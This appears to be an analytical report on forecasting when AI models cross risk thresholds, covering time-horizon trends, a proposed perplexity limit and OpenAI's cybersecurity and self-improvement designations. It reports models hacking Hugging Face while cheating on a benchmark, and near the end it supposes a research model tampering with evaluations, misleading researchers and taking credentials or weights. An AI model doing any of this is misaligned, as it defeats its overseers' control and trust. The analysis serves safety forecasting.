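Suppose a forecaster assumes a model will cross an AI research threshold when its horizon reaches 40 hours, a normal working week, but the threshold requires 160 hours. On the slower trend, the crossing comes 414 days later than forecast. Picking the wrong one of METR's two trends for the 40-hour target would have caused a smaller error, 354 days.

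Forecasters can easily set the target wrong by a factor of four without noticing. If a threshold describes a model that can do a week's research, they have to decide how often the model must succeed. If half the time is enough, the target is 40 hours on METR's usual scale, which uses 50% reliability. If the model must succeed 80% of the time, the target on that scale is about 160 hours, because horizons at 80% reliability are usually about a quarter as long as those at 50%.

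An error in the target shifts the forecast date by a fixed amount, while an error in the trend grows with every doubling left before the crossing. METR's two trends differ by 118 days per doubling. At the slower rate, a fourfold error in the target shifts the date by 414 days, which is more than the choice of trend does if the crossing is less than about three and a half doublings away (414 ÷ 118 ≈ 3.5). Someone forecasting a crossing in the next year or two should therefore worry at least as much about what the threshold means as about the trend.

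An error in the current value works the same way. If testers measure a horizon of 5 hours and better tools would have shown 7 hours, the true crossing date is about half a doubling earlier, which is 100 days on the slower trend and 43 days on the faster one.

### When the line bends or runs out

The formula assumes that the doubling time, D, stays the same until the crossing. If D fell from 207 days to 89 after the first doubling, the horizon would grow from 5 hours to 40 in 385 days instead of 621. If D rose from 89 days to 207, the same growth would take 503 days instead of 267. Forecasters usually recognise such a change late, because a single strong model could be an outlier and it takes several to establish a new slope.

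It is unclear whether a trend fitted only to recent models or one fitted to a longer period gives the right slope. The recent trend has fewer points, so one unusual model can change its slope, while the longer trend includes models that developers built in quite different ways. It is more honest to give a date for each slope, with its probability, than to average them into one date that neither trend supports.

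Models can also reach a test's maximum score, as Gemini 3 Pro nearly did on Google DeepMind's older hacking benchmark. Time horizons have no fixed maximum, but METR can measure a 160-hour horizon only with tasks that take people about that long. Each attempt to time a skilled person on such a task takes four weeks of that person's time. A forecast that depends on the horizon reaching 160 hours may therefore be hard to check when its date arrives.

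For scores with a maximum, researchers commonly fit an S-shaped curve, which rises slowly at first, steeply in the middle and slowly again near the top. On a standard version, the logistic curve, the natural logarithm of p ÷ (1 − p) rises at a constant rate, where p is the share of tasks solved. This logarithm rises by 2.2 as the score goes from 50% to 90%, and by another 2.4 from 90% to 99%, so the last nine points take longer than the forty before them. Setting the target at 95% rather than 90% can therefore add months to the forecast, even if the forecaster means the same level of capability by both. If 8% of a benchmark's tasks are faulty and reject correct answers, models that don't cheat will level off around 92% and never reach 95%.

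### A forecast for January 2026

In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (February 2025), Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues compared six ways of using trends to predict how well AI agents would do on three benchmarks about a year later. The simplest methods fitted an S-shaped curve relating benchmark scores directly to either a model's release date or the computing power used to train it. The others first predicted a measure of general ability, then used it to predict benchmark scores.

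One of these measures is the Elo rating from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and pick the better one. The other is a single number that summarises a model's scores on many benchmarks and accounts for about 80% of the variation between models. The researchers first fitted a straight line to predict each measure from release date or computing power, using only models that no earlier model had beaten. They then fitted an S-shaped curve to predict the benchmark score from that measure, using all the models. This helps when a new benchmark has results for only a handful of leading models, because general ratings cover many more.

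The researchers compared the routes on 38 existing models by fitting the curves to the older ones and predicting the newer ones. The table shows the typical error for the leading models; 0.10 means ten percentage points.

| Route to the benchmark score | From release date | From training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 0.125 | 0.119 |
| Through Elo | 0.095 | 0.197 |
| Through the benchmark summary | 0.082 | 0.105 |

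The forecast uses release date and Elo, the second-best method, because companies no longer publish the training compute of most leading models, while Elo ratings exist for nearly all of them. Some of the backtests covered only two months ahead, so they are weak evidence about a forecast for the following January.

Pimpale and colleagues then ran 17 models on SWE-bench Verified and Cybench with a simple setup of two command shells and a file editor, and a limit of 50 messages. Claude 3.5 Sonnet fixed about 33% of the software issues in SWE-bench Verified, while the best public entry using the same model fixed 62.2% with a more elaborate setup. They therefore made a low forecast from their own runs and a high one that added public leaderboard results. For RE-Bench, they had only METR's scores for eight models, which METR had obtained with little effort to improve the models' performance.

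The table sets these forecasts against the scores that resolved AI Digest's survey.

| Benchmark | Low forecast | High forecast | Best score in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 54% | 87% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 55% | 66% | 82% |
| RE-Bench | 0.73 | none | 1.13 |

The high forecast was six points too high on SWE-bench Verified and 16 points too low on Cybench. The worst miss was on RE-Bench, where the central estimate for reaching a score of 1, the level of the expert reference solutions, was December 2026. Gemini 3 Pro passed that score in November 2025. That date is inside the researchers' 95% interval, but the interval would have been hard to miss because it ran from August 2025 to May 2033.

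The comparison is imperfect because Gemini 3 Pro's score covers five of the seven RE-Bench tasks and the forecast was based on lightly prepared models. Nearly all the researchers' data came from models that improved through more pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. OpenAI's o1 had just shown that models could gain a lot by reasoning for longer before answering. The researchers warned that this could make even their high forecasts too low, and it probably did on two of the three benchmarks.

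AI Digest didn't require its respondents to use any particular method. Their median forecasts nearly matched the high forecasts for SWE-bench Verified and Cybench, and were almost exactly right on RE-Bench. Three benchmarks are too few to show whether fitted curves or groups of forecasters do better, but the curves had no obvious advantage here.

Pimpale and colleagues also forecast when agents would reach 90%. For SWE-bench Verified, they gave March 2026 with strong preparation and January 2028 with their simple tools. The dates are 22 months apart even though the benchmark and fitting method are the same, and the later date falls outside the 95% interval for the earlier one, which ends in September 2027. The researchers got their intervals by refitting the curves to 10,000 random resamples of the data. The intervals therefore reflect how much the forecast depends on the particular results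 they had, but not how much harder someone else might try to raise scores. On Cybench the gap was only six months (December 2026 against June 2027), probably because few people had yet tried hard to raise scores on it.

The high line is the better guide to when a dangerous ability will arrive, since attackers will also look for good tools. When a developer announces a crossing depends on its own testers. If they use simple tools, the announcement may come closer to the low line's date, unless the developer allows for the difference.

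### Thresholds without a score

The researchers chose 90% as "an arbitrary marker of strong performance". That is fine for a study of benchmarks, but no safety framework attaches a consequence to scoring 90% on SWE-bench Verified. Forecasting when a model will reach a threshold requires a score that shows it has done so, and Anthropic's and OpenAI's frameworks don't include one.

METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI* is a template for companies whose models are behind the best. It lists benchmarks for weapons, hacking and AI research, with a blank beside each for the score that should trigger fuller testing. To help companies fill in the blanks, it gives reference results. On BioLP-Bench, a test about laboratory protocols, the average expert scores 38.4%, OpenAI's o1 33% and GPT-4o 20%. METR warns that simple benchmarks are "only an approximate proxy" for dangerous abilities and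 sets the trigger well below expert level. A date calculated from such a trigger is therefore when fuller testing should start, which could be long before a model crosses the dangerous-capability threshold.

For dangerous-capability thresholds, METR suggests that companies publish two kinds of score. One is low enough that any model below it has almost certainly not reached the threshold. The other is the company's best estimate of how a model would score if it had reached the threshold. Publishing both would help forecasters separate two dates that they usually have to guess together. A precautionary designation becomes likely when a model passes the first score, and the capability probably arrives around the second. If the two scores were time horizons of 10 and 40 hours, getting from one to the other would take two doublings, or between 178 and 414 days.

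Under the template, staff also send the chief executive regular forecasts of when models will reach the lower triggers, and send estimates to an outside auditor every three to six months. A company that did this for a few years would have a record of dated predictions, which no threshold has so far.

### OpenAI's proposed limit on perplexity

OpenAI has since suggested a limit that would be numerical from the start. On 22 November 2026, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argued in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* that developers should agree on common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not pass them until they can better understand and monitor their models. He published OpenAI's own figures back to GPT-3.5, which AI companies normally keep secret.

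Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. If the model gave probability p to the token that came next, its loss on that token is −ln p. The average loss over text the model did not see in training is the log-perplexity, which is the scale of Pachocki's figures. Assuming he uses natural logarithms, as is usual, each figure can be converted into the probability that the model typically gives to the right token (strictly, a geometric average).

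| Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the right token | What OpenAI's models could do |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | 37% | Converse fluently |
| 0.91 (GPT-4) | 40% | Make productive use of step-by-step reasoning |
| Below 0.8 | 45% or more | New abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| About 0.76 | 47% | Answer long-standing open questions in mathematics |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | About 50% | Unknown |

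Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* describes the text as a fixed sample of OpenAI's internal code. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* reports that Pachocki chose it because OpenAI relies on these numbers most, and that he concedes code is a poor guide to the general ability of older models such as GPT-2 and GPT-3.

A limit of this kind would remove the third step of the forecast, working out what score amounts to "meaningful" help for a novice, because the limit would already be a score. Testers' skill would also matter much less, since measuring perplexity doesn't require giving the model tools or repeated attempts. The loss is also unusually predictable. *GPT 4.5*, a set of notes on a discussion at OpenAI about that model, describes how developers can predict the loss as they scale models up, though the link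 between the loss and how good a model seems to users is far less straightforward.

However, the loss is easier to predict from computing power than from the calendar. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in the blog post *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's values hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, and began to improve again with GPT-5.3. Someone extending the chart's line at the end of 2025 would have expected very little improvement in 2026. Instead, OpenAI went from somewhere near GPT-4's 0.91 to 0.76 or lower in under a year. At that pace, going from 0.76 to 0.70 would take less than five months, whereas it would take many years at the pace of the previous three years.

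Pachocki expects improvement to speed up again. OpenAI attributes the steep improvement in 2026 mainly to long-term research and investment in computing, and only partly to automation. But Free Press Journal reports that he thinks AI could produce a surge of fundamental advances in pretraining "as soon as 2027". If he is right, developers would reach a perplexity limit much sooner than any current trend implies. OpenAI's staff would see the limit approaching during a training run, but outsiders would depend on the company to keep publishing its figures, and no comparable figures are available from other developers.

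### The same number, different abilities

A forecaster who knew exactly when OpenAI would reach 0.70 still wouldn't know what the model could do. Pachocki writes that it was "not at all clear a priori" that the abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics would appear at the values where they did. He expects more new abilities between 0.68 and 0.70, but OpenAI doesn't know what they will be and may not be testing for them. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of AI, wrote in a post quoted by Mowshowitz that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear where on the chart.

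Earlier models raised the same problem. *To me GPT-3 feels much (much) closer to my mainline*, a forum discussion of GPT-3, includes the complaint that a score of 0.80 on an older text benchmark, where lower is better, doesn't explain why such a model is useful when one at 0.90 is largely useless. Next-token prediction averages over a huge number of tiny tasks, most of them easy. A model that learns to follow a long proof may improve on only a few tokens in a thousand, so a large gain in ability can change the average very little.

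Inferring danger from loss gets harder near the bottom of the scale. Text is never fully predictable, so loss has a floor that no model can get below, and nobody knows where it is. Mint's *Explained* reports Pachocki's warning that smaller improvements will correspond to larger leaps in intelligence as models approach this floor. If the floor were 0.60, going from 0.76 to 0.70 would remove 0.06 of the remaining 0.16, or more than a third of the avoidable error. If it were 0.30, the same step would remove about an eighth. The two cases could differ greatly in danger, and the published figures don't distinguish them.

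This uncertainty is also the best argument for the proposal. Safety frameworks list dangers that somebody has thought of, and developers can test only for those. A limit on perplexity would make developers stop before they reach a range where they expect surprises. If the limit comes early enough, it can be a useful safeguard even if nobody can forecast which abilities would emerge.

The more serious objection is that models can become dangerous without reaching the limit. Pachocki acknowledges that perplexity leaves out gains from outside pretraining. Step-by-step reasoning, for example, makes models far more capable without lowering perplexity. Mowshowitz reads the chart as showing that nearly all of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came from reasoning and other work after pretraining, except for the larger GPT-4.5. OpenAI first treated a model as High for biological risk in July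 2025, while perplexity was flat, so a forecaster watching only perplexity would have had no reason to expect it. A limit could widen the gap between perplexity and capability, because a developer that has to stop improving its pretraining can move the money into reinforcement learning and better tools.

OpenAI allows for some of this in a separate statement on superintelligence, where it calls perplexity its "closest approximation of model IQ" and recommends using it alongside other evaluations. It also accepts that interpreting shared standards will take some judgement. Both positions are sensible, but they bring back part of the uncertainty that a purely numerical limit would have removed. If other evaluations can trigger the limit, forecasters must also predict how developers will interpret them.

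Losses are also hard to compare between companies, because each company trains and tests on different data and splits text into tokens differently. If one company's tokens are longer, so that the same text has 10% fewer of them, a model that predicts the text equally well has a loss of 0.89 per token instead of 0.80. That difference is larger than the one between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters would correct for the difference in tokens, but not for the differences in data. Mowshowitz notes a concern that OpenAI's chart may not correct for a change of tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, in which case some of the flat stretch could be an artefact. The philosopher Toby Ord has raised the broader worry that the shape of the whole curve is an artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this but can't rule it out, since OpenAI admits that its test sample is small.

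PYMNTS reports that Microsoft's AI chief also objected that companies' scores are not directly comparable, and that Google DeepMind researchers said a low score does not prove accuracy. The second point is true but matters less here, because a model that is often wrong can still be good at hacking. But at METR, Ajeya Cotra called perplexity a natural metric to set limits around, and a colleague who posts as Tenobrus thought it much better than a limit on computing power alone, since much of the recent acceleration comes from using computing power more efficiently. Mowshowitz thinks comparisons between companies can wait, and that each should start by publishing its own models' scores over time. That would be enough for forecasting, which needs a consistent series from one developer more than a ranking.

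Pachocki did not name a first limit, so there is no crossing date to forecast yet. He would let developers exceed the limit once they reach a concrete milestone in monitoring, such as a successor to today's method of reading a model's written reasoning. International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) cites a Reuters report that the proposal doesn't specify the milestone, how to measure it or who would verify it.

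## OpenAI's move from High to Critical in cybersecurity in 2026

As long as developers have no numerical limits, forecasters have to work with thresholds written in words. Cybersecurity has the fullest record of how such thresholds work in practice, because it is the only domain in which OpenAI has rated a model Critical, the top of its scale. OpenAI rated o3-mini Low in cybersecurity in early 2025 and had declared Astra Critical by September 2026.

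| Date | Model | OpenAI's position |
|---|---|---|
| 25 February 2025 | Deep Research | Medium |
| November 2025 | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | Below High, but expects models to cross it "in the near future" |
| 10 December 2025 | Upcoming models | Plans as though each new one could reach High |
| 5 February 2026 | GPT-5.3-Codex | Treats the model as High because it cannot rule High out |
| 7 August 2026 | Astra | Cannot rule out Critical, but does not designate the model |
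| 18 August 2026 | Astra | The model "may meet" Critical |
| 1 September 2026 | Astra | Believes that the model meets Critical |

### Medium, and two warnings about High

OpenAI's evidence for Medium came from capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a deliberately vulnerable system and find a hidden string of text. OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* (2025) rated the model Medium because it had become good enough at exploiting real-world flaws. Deep Research could also search the web, where it sometimes found published solutions. OpenAI counted those successes in its most generous estimate and still found that no model reached High. It did not cite uncertainty as a reason for either finding.

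OpenAI continued to rate its models below High in cybersecurity for the rest of 2025. GPT-5-Codex was better at hacking than its predecessors but did not reach the threshold, according to the *GPT-5-Codex system card*. Scores on the capture-the-flag exercises rose from 27% for GPT-5 in August to 76% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November. OpenAI wrote in the *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max system card* that it expected models to cross High in the near future, the same phrase it had used about biology in February. On 10 December, it said in *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025) that it was planning and evaluating as though each new model could reach High.

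Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) noted that OpenAI had given a similar warning about biology in June and had released a High model in July. The High model in cybersecurity came 57 days after the warning, compared with 29 days in biology, so a forecast based on the biology precedent would have been too early. Between the cybersecurity warning and that release, OpenAI released one more model that it judged very capable but below High, according to its *GPT-5.2-Codex system card*.

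The December post also describes High differently from OpenAI's framework, which requires a model to automate either whole operations or the finding and exploiting of flaws. In the post, a High model can either develop working zero-day exploits against well-defended systems or meaningfully assist with complex, stealthy intrusions. The first ability sounds more like the framework's Critical level. The second sounds easier to reach than the framework's High level, because a model can assist with an intrusion without automating it. Forecasters using the post could therefore have been predicting a different event from those using the framework.

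### High as a precaution

OpenAI decides whether a model might be High using early-warning tests it calls canary thresholds, which are minimum scores on three benchmarks. Each benchmark corresponds to a skill that OpenAI found in every severe attack it analysed: finding and exploiting flaws, carrying an operation through to the end, and working consistently. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes excelling on all three as necessary but not sufficient for High. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass all three. OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that the model was High, but could no longer rule it out.

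GPT-5.3-Codex clearly outperformed GPT-5.2-Codex only on simulated networks, where it completed 12 of 15 scenarios and its predecessor completed eight. On CVE-Bench, which measures how consistently a model exploits flaws in web applications, it scored 90% to its predecessor's 87%. It matched its predecessor on capture-the-flag exercises, so the scores that OpenAI had publicised in December did not change when the classification did.

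OpenAI had kept GPT-5.2-Codex below High because it lacked consistency, the skill that CVE-Bench tests. If the decision depended on that benchmark, the required score was between 87% and 90%. OpenAI ran 34 challenges three times each, so GPT-5.2-Codex and the model that reached High differed by about three attempts out of 102. No outsider could have forecast the crossing from such a small difference.

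Irregular, a company that evaluates models' hacking skills, tested GPT-5.3-Codex for OpenAI. The model did better than GPT-5.2-Codex on simulated network attacks (86% against 68%) and slightly worse at finding and exploiting flaws (72% against 75%). It solved nothing on CyScenarioBench, which requires a model to plan and carry out an attack in many stages. That benchmark is the closest of Irregular's tests to the "whole operations" in OpenAI's definition. Irregular's *Model Evaluation* called High a "conservative deployment posture". That seems fair, because by 5 February OpenAI's tests could no longer show that a model was below the threshold, but there was little sign that GPT-5.3-Codex could do what the threshold describes.

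### "Cannot rule out", twice

In February, OpenAI designated GPT-5.3-Codex as High because it could not rule out that the model had reached that level. In August, it used almost the same words about Astra and Critical, but did not consider this uncertainty enough for a designation.

According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the evidence consisted of internal evaluations from the previous few days and expert assessments, and OpenAI reached its conclusion the night before publishing. Although the evidence was so recent, OpenAI began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent. On 18 August, it wrote that it required its strictest security for work with Astra because the model might be Critical. OpenAI therefore treated Astra as Critical in most practical respects from 7 August onwards, without classifying it as Critical.

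One reason for the difference is that GPT-5.3-Codex was ready for release and OpenAI had to decide on its safeguards, while Astra was still in development and more tests were still to come. OpenAI also had a reason to wait, because it must halt development after a Critical designation until it has specified adequate safeguards. It restarted its largest training run on 28 August, once new safety requirements were in place, declared Astra Critical four days later and began releasing it two days after that. OpenAI has not suggested that the state of its safeguards affected when it made the declaration, and the extra evaluations also took time. But a forecaster should allow for the possibility that a company will finish its safeguards before applying the label.

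### The evidence for Critical

In September, OpenAI reported results from benchmarks and expert-led tests. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. Because Astra might have seen those flaws in training, OpenAI assembled 20 more recent ones, and Astra did much better on them than GPT-5.6 Sol, the previous leading model. Astra also discovered two new flaws during that test. In the expert-led tests, it found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system and built working attacks from them.

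OpenAI's wording became firmer as this evidence came in. By 3 September, it had stopped writing that it "believed" Astra met the threshold, and both the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) and OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) state this as fact. OpenAI has never been as definite about High in biology. The system card treats Astra as High in biology only as a precaution, and OpenAI acknowledges that laboratory trials may change its assessment.

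The published evidence does not yet cover everything in the definition, which requires exploits in "many" hardened critical systems. A browser and an operating system are hard targets, but two systems may not count as "many". The definition also excludes human intervention, and whether the tests meet that requirement depends largely on how much the experts did after each test started.

Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reported more mixed results. It tested the model on 226 challenges involving real, current software and hardware with no planted flaws. Astra solved 86 and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. Astra found several previously unknown flaws in widely used products, but neither model solved any challenge in the hardest category. Irregular concluded that Astra could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, but that its abilities "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets".

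The model's failures against "fully hardened" targets in Irregular's tests are hard to reconcile with OpenAI's account of a hardened browser and operating system, unless Irregular defines the term more strictly. Tests give a lower bound on ability, so OpenAI's successes are better evidence than Irregular's failures. Still, two competent testers examined the same model at about the same time and described its ability against hardened targets in nearly opposite terms, so a forecaster could not have predicted precisely, a year ahead, whether a model would have that ability.

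### One forecaster's dates

The cybersecurity question in Metaculus' set on risk thresholds had a single forecaster. On 16 November 2025, Metaculus showed that person's dates as 20 April 2026 for High and 23 April 2027 for Critical. The date for High was 74 days too late, and the date for Critical was 234 days too late. The forecaster expected OpenAI to take 368 days to go from High to Critical, but it took 208. Of the 234-day error, 74 days came from dating High too late and 160 came from expecting too long a gap.

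These misses are modest. If the daily chance of each crossing was constant from 16 November, the forecaster's dates imply a 30% chance of High by 5 February and a 32% chance of Critical by 1 September, and events with those odds are common. By the same method, the single Metaculus forecast for biology implied only a 4% chance of a crossing as early as the real one.

If precautions had counted in the question about Critical, as they effectively did in the one about High, the answer would have been 7 August. The second date would then have been 259 days too late, and the gap between High and Critical would have been 183 days.

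More people forecast Medium, the lower level. Ten forecasters on Metaculus gave a 90% chance of Medium by the end of 2025, on a copy of the question that Harvard's AI Safety Student Team contributed. Another copy, with eight forecasters, resolved as Yes (Metaculus). But OpenAI had declared Medium in February 2025, so anybody who answered after that could have looked it up. For the dates of High and Critical, only the lone forecaster's predictions seem to be available to score. AI Digest's survey had hundreds of respondents but covered only Medium. Its respondents erred in the same direction on hacking ability. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports that their median forecast for the best Cybench score was 20 points too low.

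### What the UK trend implied

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures the length of hacking tasks that models can complete, based on how long the tasks would take human experts. It requires an 80% success rate, stricter than METR's usual 50%, and limits models to 2.5 million tokens per task so that results stay comparable. In November 2025, AISI estimated that this time horizon was doubling every 8 months, and in February 2026 it lowered the estimate to 4.7 months. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than either trend predicted.

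A forecaster could have used these rates with the doubling formula to estimate how long after High a model would reach Critical. But it is hard to decide how much longer a Critical model's tasks should be than a High model's. The table starts from 5 February 2026, when OpenAI declared High.

| Growth needed from High to Critical | Doubling every 8 months | Doubling every 4.7 months |
|---|---|---|
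| 2 times | October 2026 | June 2026 |
| 4 times | June 2027 | November 2026 |
| 8 times | February 2028 | April 2027 |

With the November estimate, all of these guesses give a date later than the actual one. The February estimate would have given the right date if Critical required tasks about 2.7 times as long as High did, but OpenAI's definitions give no reason to choose that figure over any other. AISI made the February estimate internally and did not publish it until May, so outsiders could not have used it to forecast in February. By May, newer models had already overtaken it.

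The size of the jump is hard to measure. In AISI's example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 has a time horizon of 16 minutes. Reaching eight hours from there takes 4.9 doublings, or 23 months at the faster rate and 39 at the slower one. Less than eight months after Sonnet 4.5 came out, AISI reported that Mythos Preview had completed all six tasks of eight hours or more in AISI's suite, on every attempt. Six tasks are too few to establish a horizon, and AISI has timed few experts on them. The longest task is only 12 hours, so the suite can't measure horizons much beyond that.

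AISI's original estimate of a 4.7-month doubling time did not depend on any single model, since it stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any one model was left out. It was also close to the doubling time for METR's software tasks, which AISI calculated as 4.2 months. A forecaster in February would have had good reasons to trust the 4.7-month figure. However, AISI writes that the evidence does not show when AI will reach any particular threshold, or how well models would do against defended systems.

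AISI also runs two simulated networks, called cyber ranges, on which a model has to carry out a whole attack. Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute* reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the 32-step corporate network. GPT-5.5 was the second, succeeding in 2 of 10 attempts, and at first no model finished the other range, which simulates an industrial control system (Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*). A newer version of Mythos Preview, which AISI received later, finished the corporate network in 6 of 10 attempts and the industrial control system in 3 of 10. AISI now reports that GPT-5.5 finished the corporate network in 3 of 10 attempts.

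Within weeks, and under the same model name, Anthropic's model went from failing on the industrial system to sometimes finishing it. Forecasters who plot one point for each release would miss improvements like this. But neither range indicates how close a model is to Critical, because OpenAI's definition is about hardened targets, and both ranges are small, undefended networks that the model starts with access to.

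### Trend, jump or judgement

*OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* (Epoch AI, July 2026) reports that Mythos and GPT-5.6 Sol were very large leaps above the earlier trend in Epoch AI's index of hacking benchmarks. The break from that trend therefore came before Astra, though Astra was another big step. Its average success rate on CyScenarioBench was 59%, compared with 27% for Sol and zero for GPT-5.3-Codex in February. OpenAI gave GPT-5.3-Codex and Sol the same label, so the label gave outsiders no sign of how quickly its models were approaching Critical.

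The jump helps explain why OpenAI reached Critical as early as 2026, but not why Astra was the first model it gave that designation. In July, Sol and a more capable unreleased model broke into Hugging Face while trying to cheat on a hacking benchmark. Epoch AI reports that they acted autonomously and used at least three previously unknown flaws in OpenAI's and Hugging Face's systems. Whether the attack meets the other part of the Critical definition, which covers novel attacks, depends on whether those systems count as hardened.

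OpenAI did not treat the attack as meeting the Critical threshold. In August it still described Sol as High. In September it called Astra the first model it had designated as Critical and said Astra had played no part in the attack. The unreleased model never received the designation. A stricter reader of the same definition could date the crossing to July, and someone who took Irregular's "fully hardened" as the standard could say it has not happened yet.

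Most likely, the jump in the spring made Critical arrive sooner, and how OpenAI interpreted "many" and "hardened" then determined which model got the label and when. The earlier trend deserves little credit, because it fits the date only if Critical requires a particular multiple of the capability required for High, and nobody had specified that multiple beforehand.

Epoch AI argues that the attack on Hugging Face should not have surprised people, because benchmarks and expert assessments had already led it to expect that frontier models could carry out such an attack. The evidence it cites is good, but its post appeared the day after OpenAI's announcement. Picking out the relevant benchmarks after the attack is much easier than publishing a predicted date in advance.

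### Mythos and a framework with no cybersecurity threshold

Anthropic's Mythos Preview was about as good at hacking as OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Their average pass rates on AISI's expert-level tasks were 68.6% and 71.4% respectively, according to Digital Watch. But Anthropic had no cybersecurity threshold, so a count of declared crossings in 2026 includes two from OpenAI and none from Anthropic, even though Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of AISI's ranges.

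In practice, Epoch AI reports, both companies restricted this level of hacking ability through special access programmes for cybersecurity and put limits on their generally available models. OpenAI continued this approach with Astra, giving a small group of testers first access to its most advanced hacking abilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). OpenAI warned that the safeguards on the public version might interrupt legitimate work, including work unrelated to cybersecurity.

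Anthropic's approach had some merit, because it could restrict Mythos without first settling what counts as a hardened system, whereas OpenAI took 25 days to get from its first doubts to its designation. But Anthropic had not committed in advance to a particular response at any level of hacking ability, so outsiders could not have used its framework to forecast the restriction, or to object if the company had released the model freely.

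A better question for forecasters might be when a developer will first withhold a model's hacking abilities from ordinary users. Unlike a company's judgement about the word "hardened", access to a model is visible to outsiders. The question would also work for OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which gave cyber defenders early access to Gemini 4 Argon. However, a company may also limit access because it is short of computing power or wants to charge more.

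The closest thing to another declaration since Astra's is Google's finding in October that it could not rule out that Argon was approaching the company's cybersecurity threshold. OpenAI has added several products to Astra's system card, including GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and a set of always-on agents called dots. The agents run on Astra, so they are not a new crossing. Critical is OpenAI's highest level, so its models will not receive a higher designation as they get better at hacking unless the company adds one when it revises its framework.

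## The thresholds for automating AI research

OpenAI first declared that one of its models had crossed its threshold for AI research on 17 November 2026, when it released GPT-6.2 Astra and published OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026). EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reports that OpenAI rated Astra High for self-improvement but rated GPT-6.2 Sol, the everyday model released with it, below that level. Anthropic was not known to have declared such a crossing by early October.

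For most of 2026, both companies reported that AI was doing a fast-growing share of their research, while their official ratings in this domain stayed the same. A forecaster who watched only the ratings would have seen no change for 19 months and then a crossed threshold.

### How OpenAI decided that Astra was High

A model reaches OpenAI's High threshold if it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a mid-career engineering assistant, relative to a 2024 baseline. A direct test would take the model away from some researchers, hire engineers for others, and compare how fast they worked. OpenAI would struggle to run that experiment, partly because nobody there still works as they did in 2024. It uses five tests instead, and thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reproduces them from the system card.

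| Test | Stage | What the model has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Internal Research Debugging | Initial | Find out why a real OpenAI experiment failed, from its code and logs |
| KernelGen 1P | Initial | Write a small program that runs faster on an OpenAI chip than a reference version, with the same output |
| NanoGPT | Secondary | Cut the time needed to train a small language model to a set level of accuracy |
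| PostTrainBench Lite | Secondary | Improve a trained model on one task within a fixed budget of time and computing power |
| MLE-Bench Revised | Secondary | Train a model on competition data and predict held-out examples |

These tests all cover parts of an engineer's job, and a computer can check the answers. An assistant also has to work out what a vague request means and notice when an experiment isn't worth running, which is harder to score. thezvi thinks there are too few tests to give a great picture, but that they are good enough when combined with OpenAI's experience of using the model internally. He singles out Astra's huge jump on NanoGPT as a sign of how quickly AI can go from not very helpful to very helpful at a task.

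Forecasters would have had trouble telling Astra and Sol apart using general measures of ability. The two models scored very close together on OpenAI's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number, yet only one of them is High. To predict the date of the crossing from such an index, a forecaster would have needed to place the threshold inside that small gap.

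OpenAI was more definite about this rating than about its first High ratings in biology and cybersecurity. It applied those because it could not rule the capability out, whereas here it determined that Astra "meets the High threshold". Under its framework, the only specific requirement at High in this domain is security controls against theft and tampering, and its High ratings in the other two domains already required the same standard. OpenAI therefore had little to gain from delaying the label. It would have far more to lose from a Critical rating, which might require it to halt development.

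In this domain, the framework's High threshold serves mainly as a warning. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that reaching it would suggest self-improvement "may be beginning to accelerate", and that by then the company would need to have made significant progress on the safety research and security required at the Critical threshold.

OpenAI calls Astra the first model it is *deploying externally* that meets High. By implication, the models it had released earlier in the autumn, including GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Terra, did not. But an earlier model that OpenAI used only internally could have met High. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI confirms that it held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it needed more time to meet its safety standards. If that model met High, the capability arrived before November, and the public learned of it only when a successor was ready for sale.

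That matters more here than in biology or hacking, where most of the danger comes from outside users. OpenAI worries mainly about what a model that does AI research could do inside the company. The model could tamper with evaluation code or give researchers misleading accounts of experiments, which would compromise the safety measures for its successors. It could also obtain credentials or model weights and run without permission. These dangers begin when staff start relying on the model, usually some time before its release.

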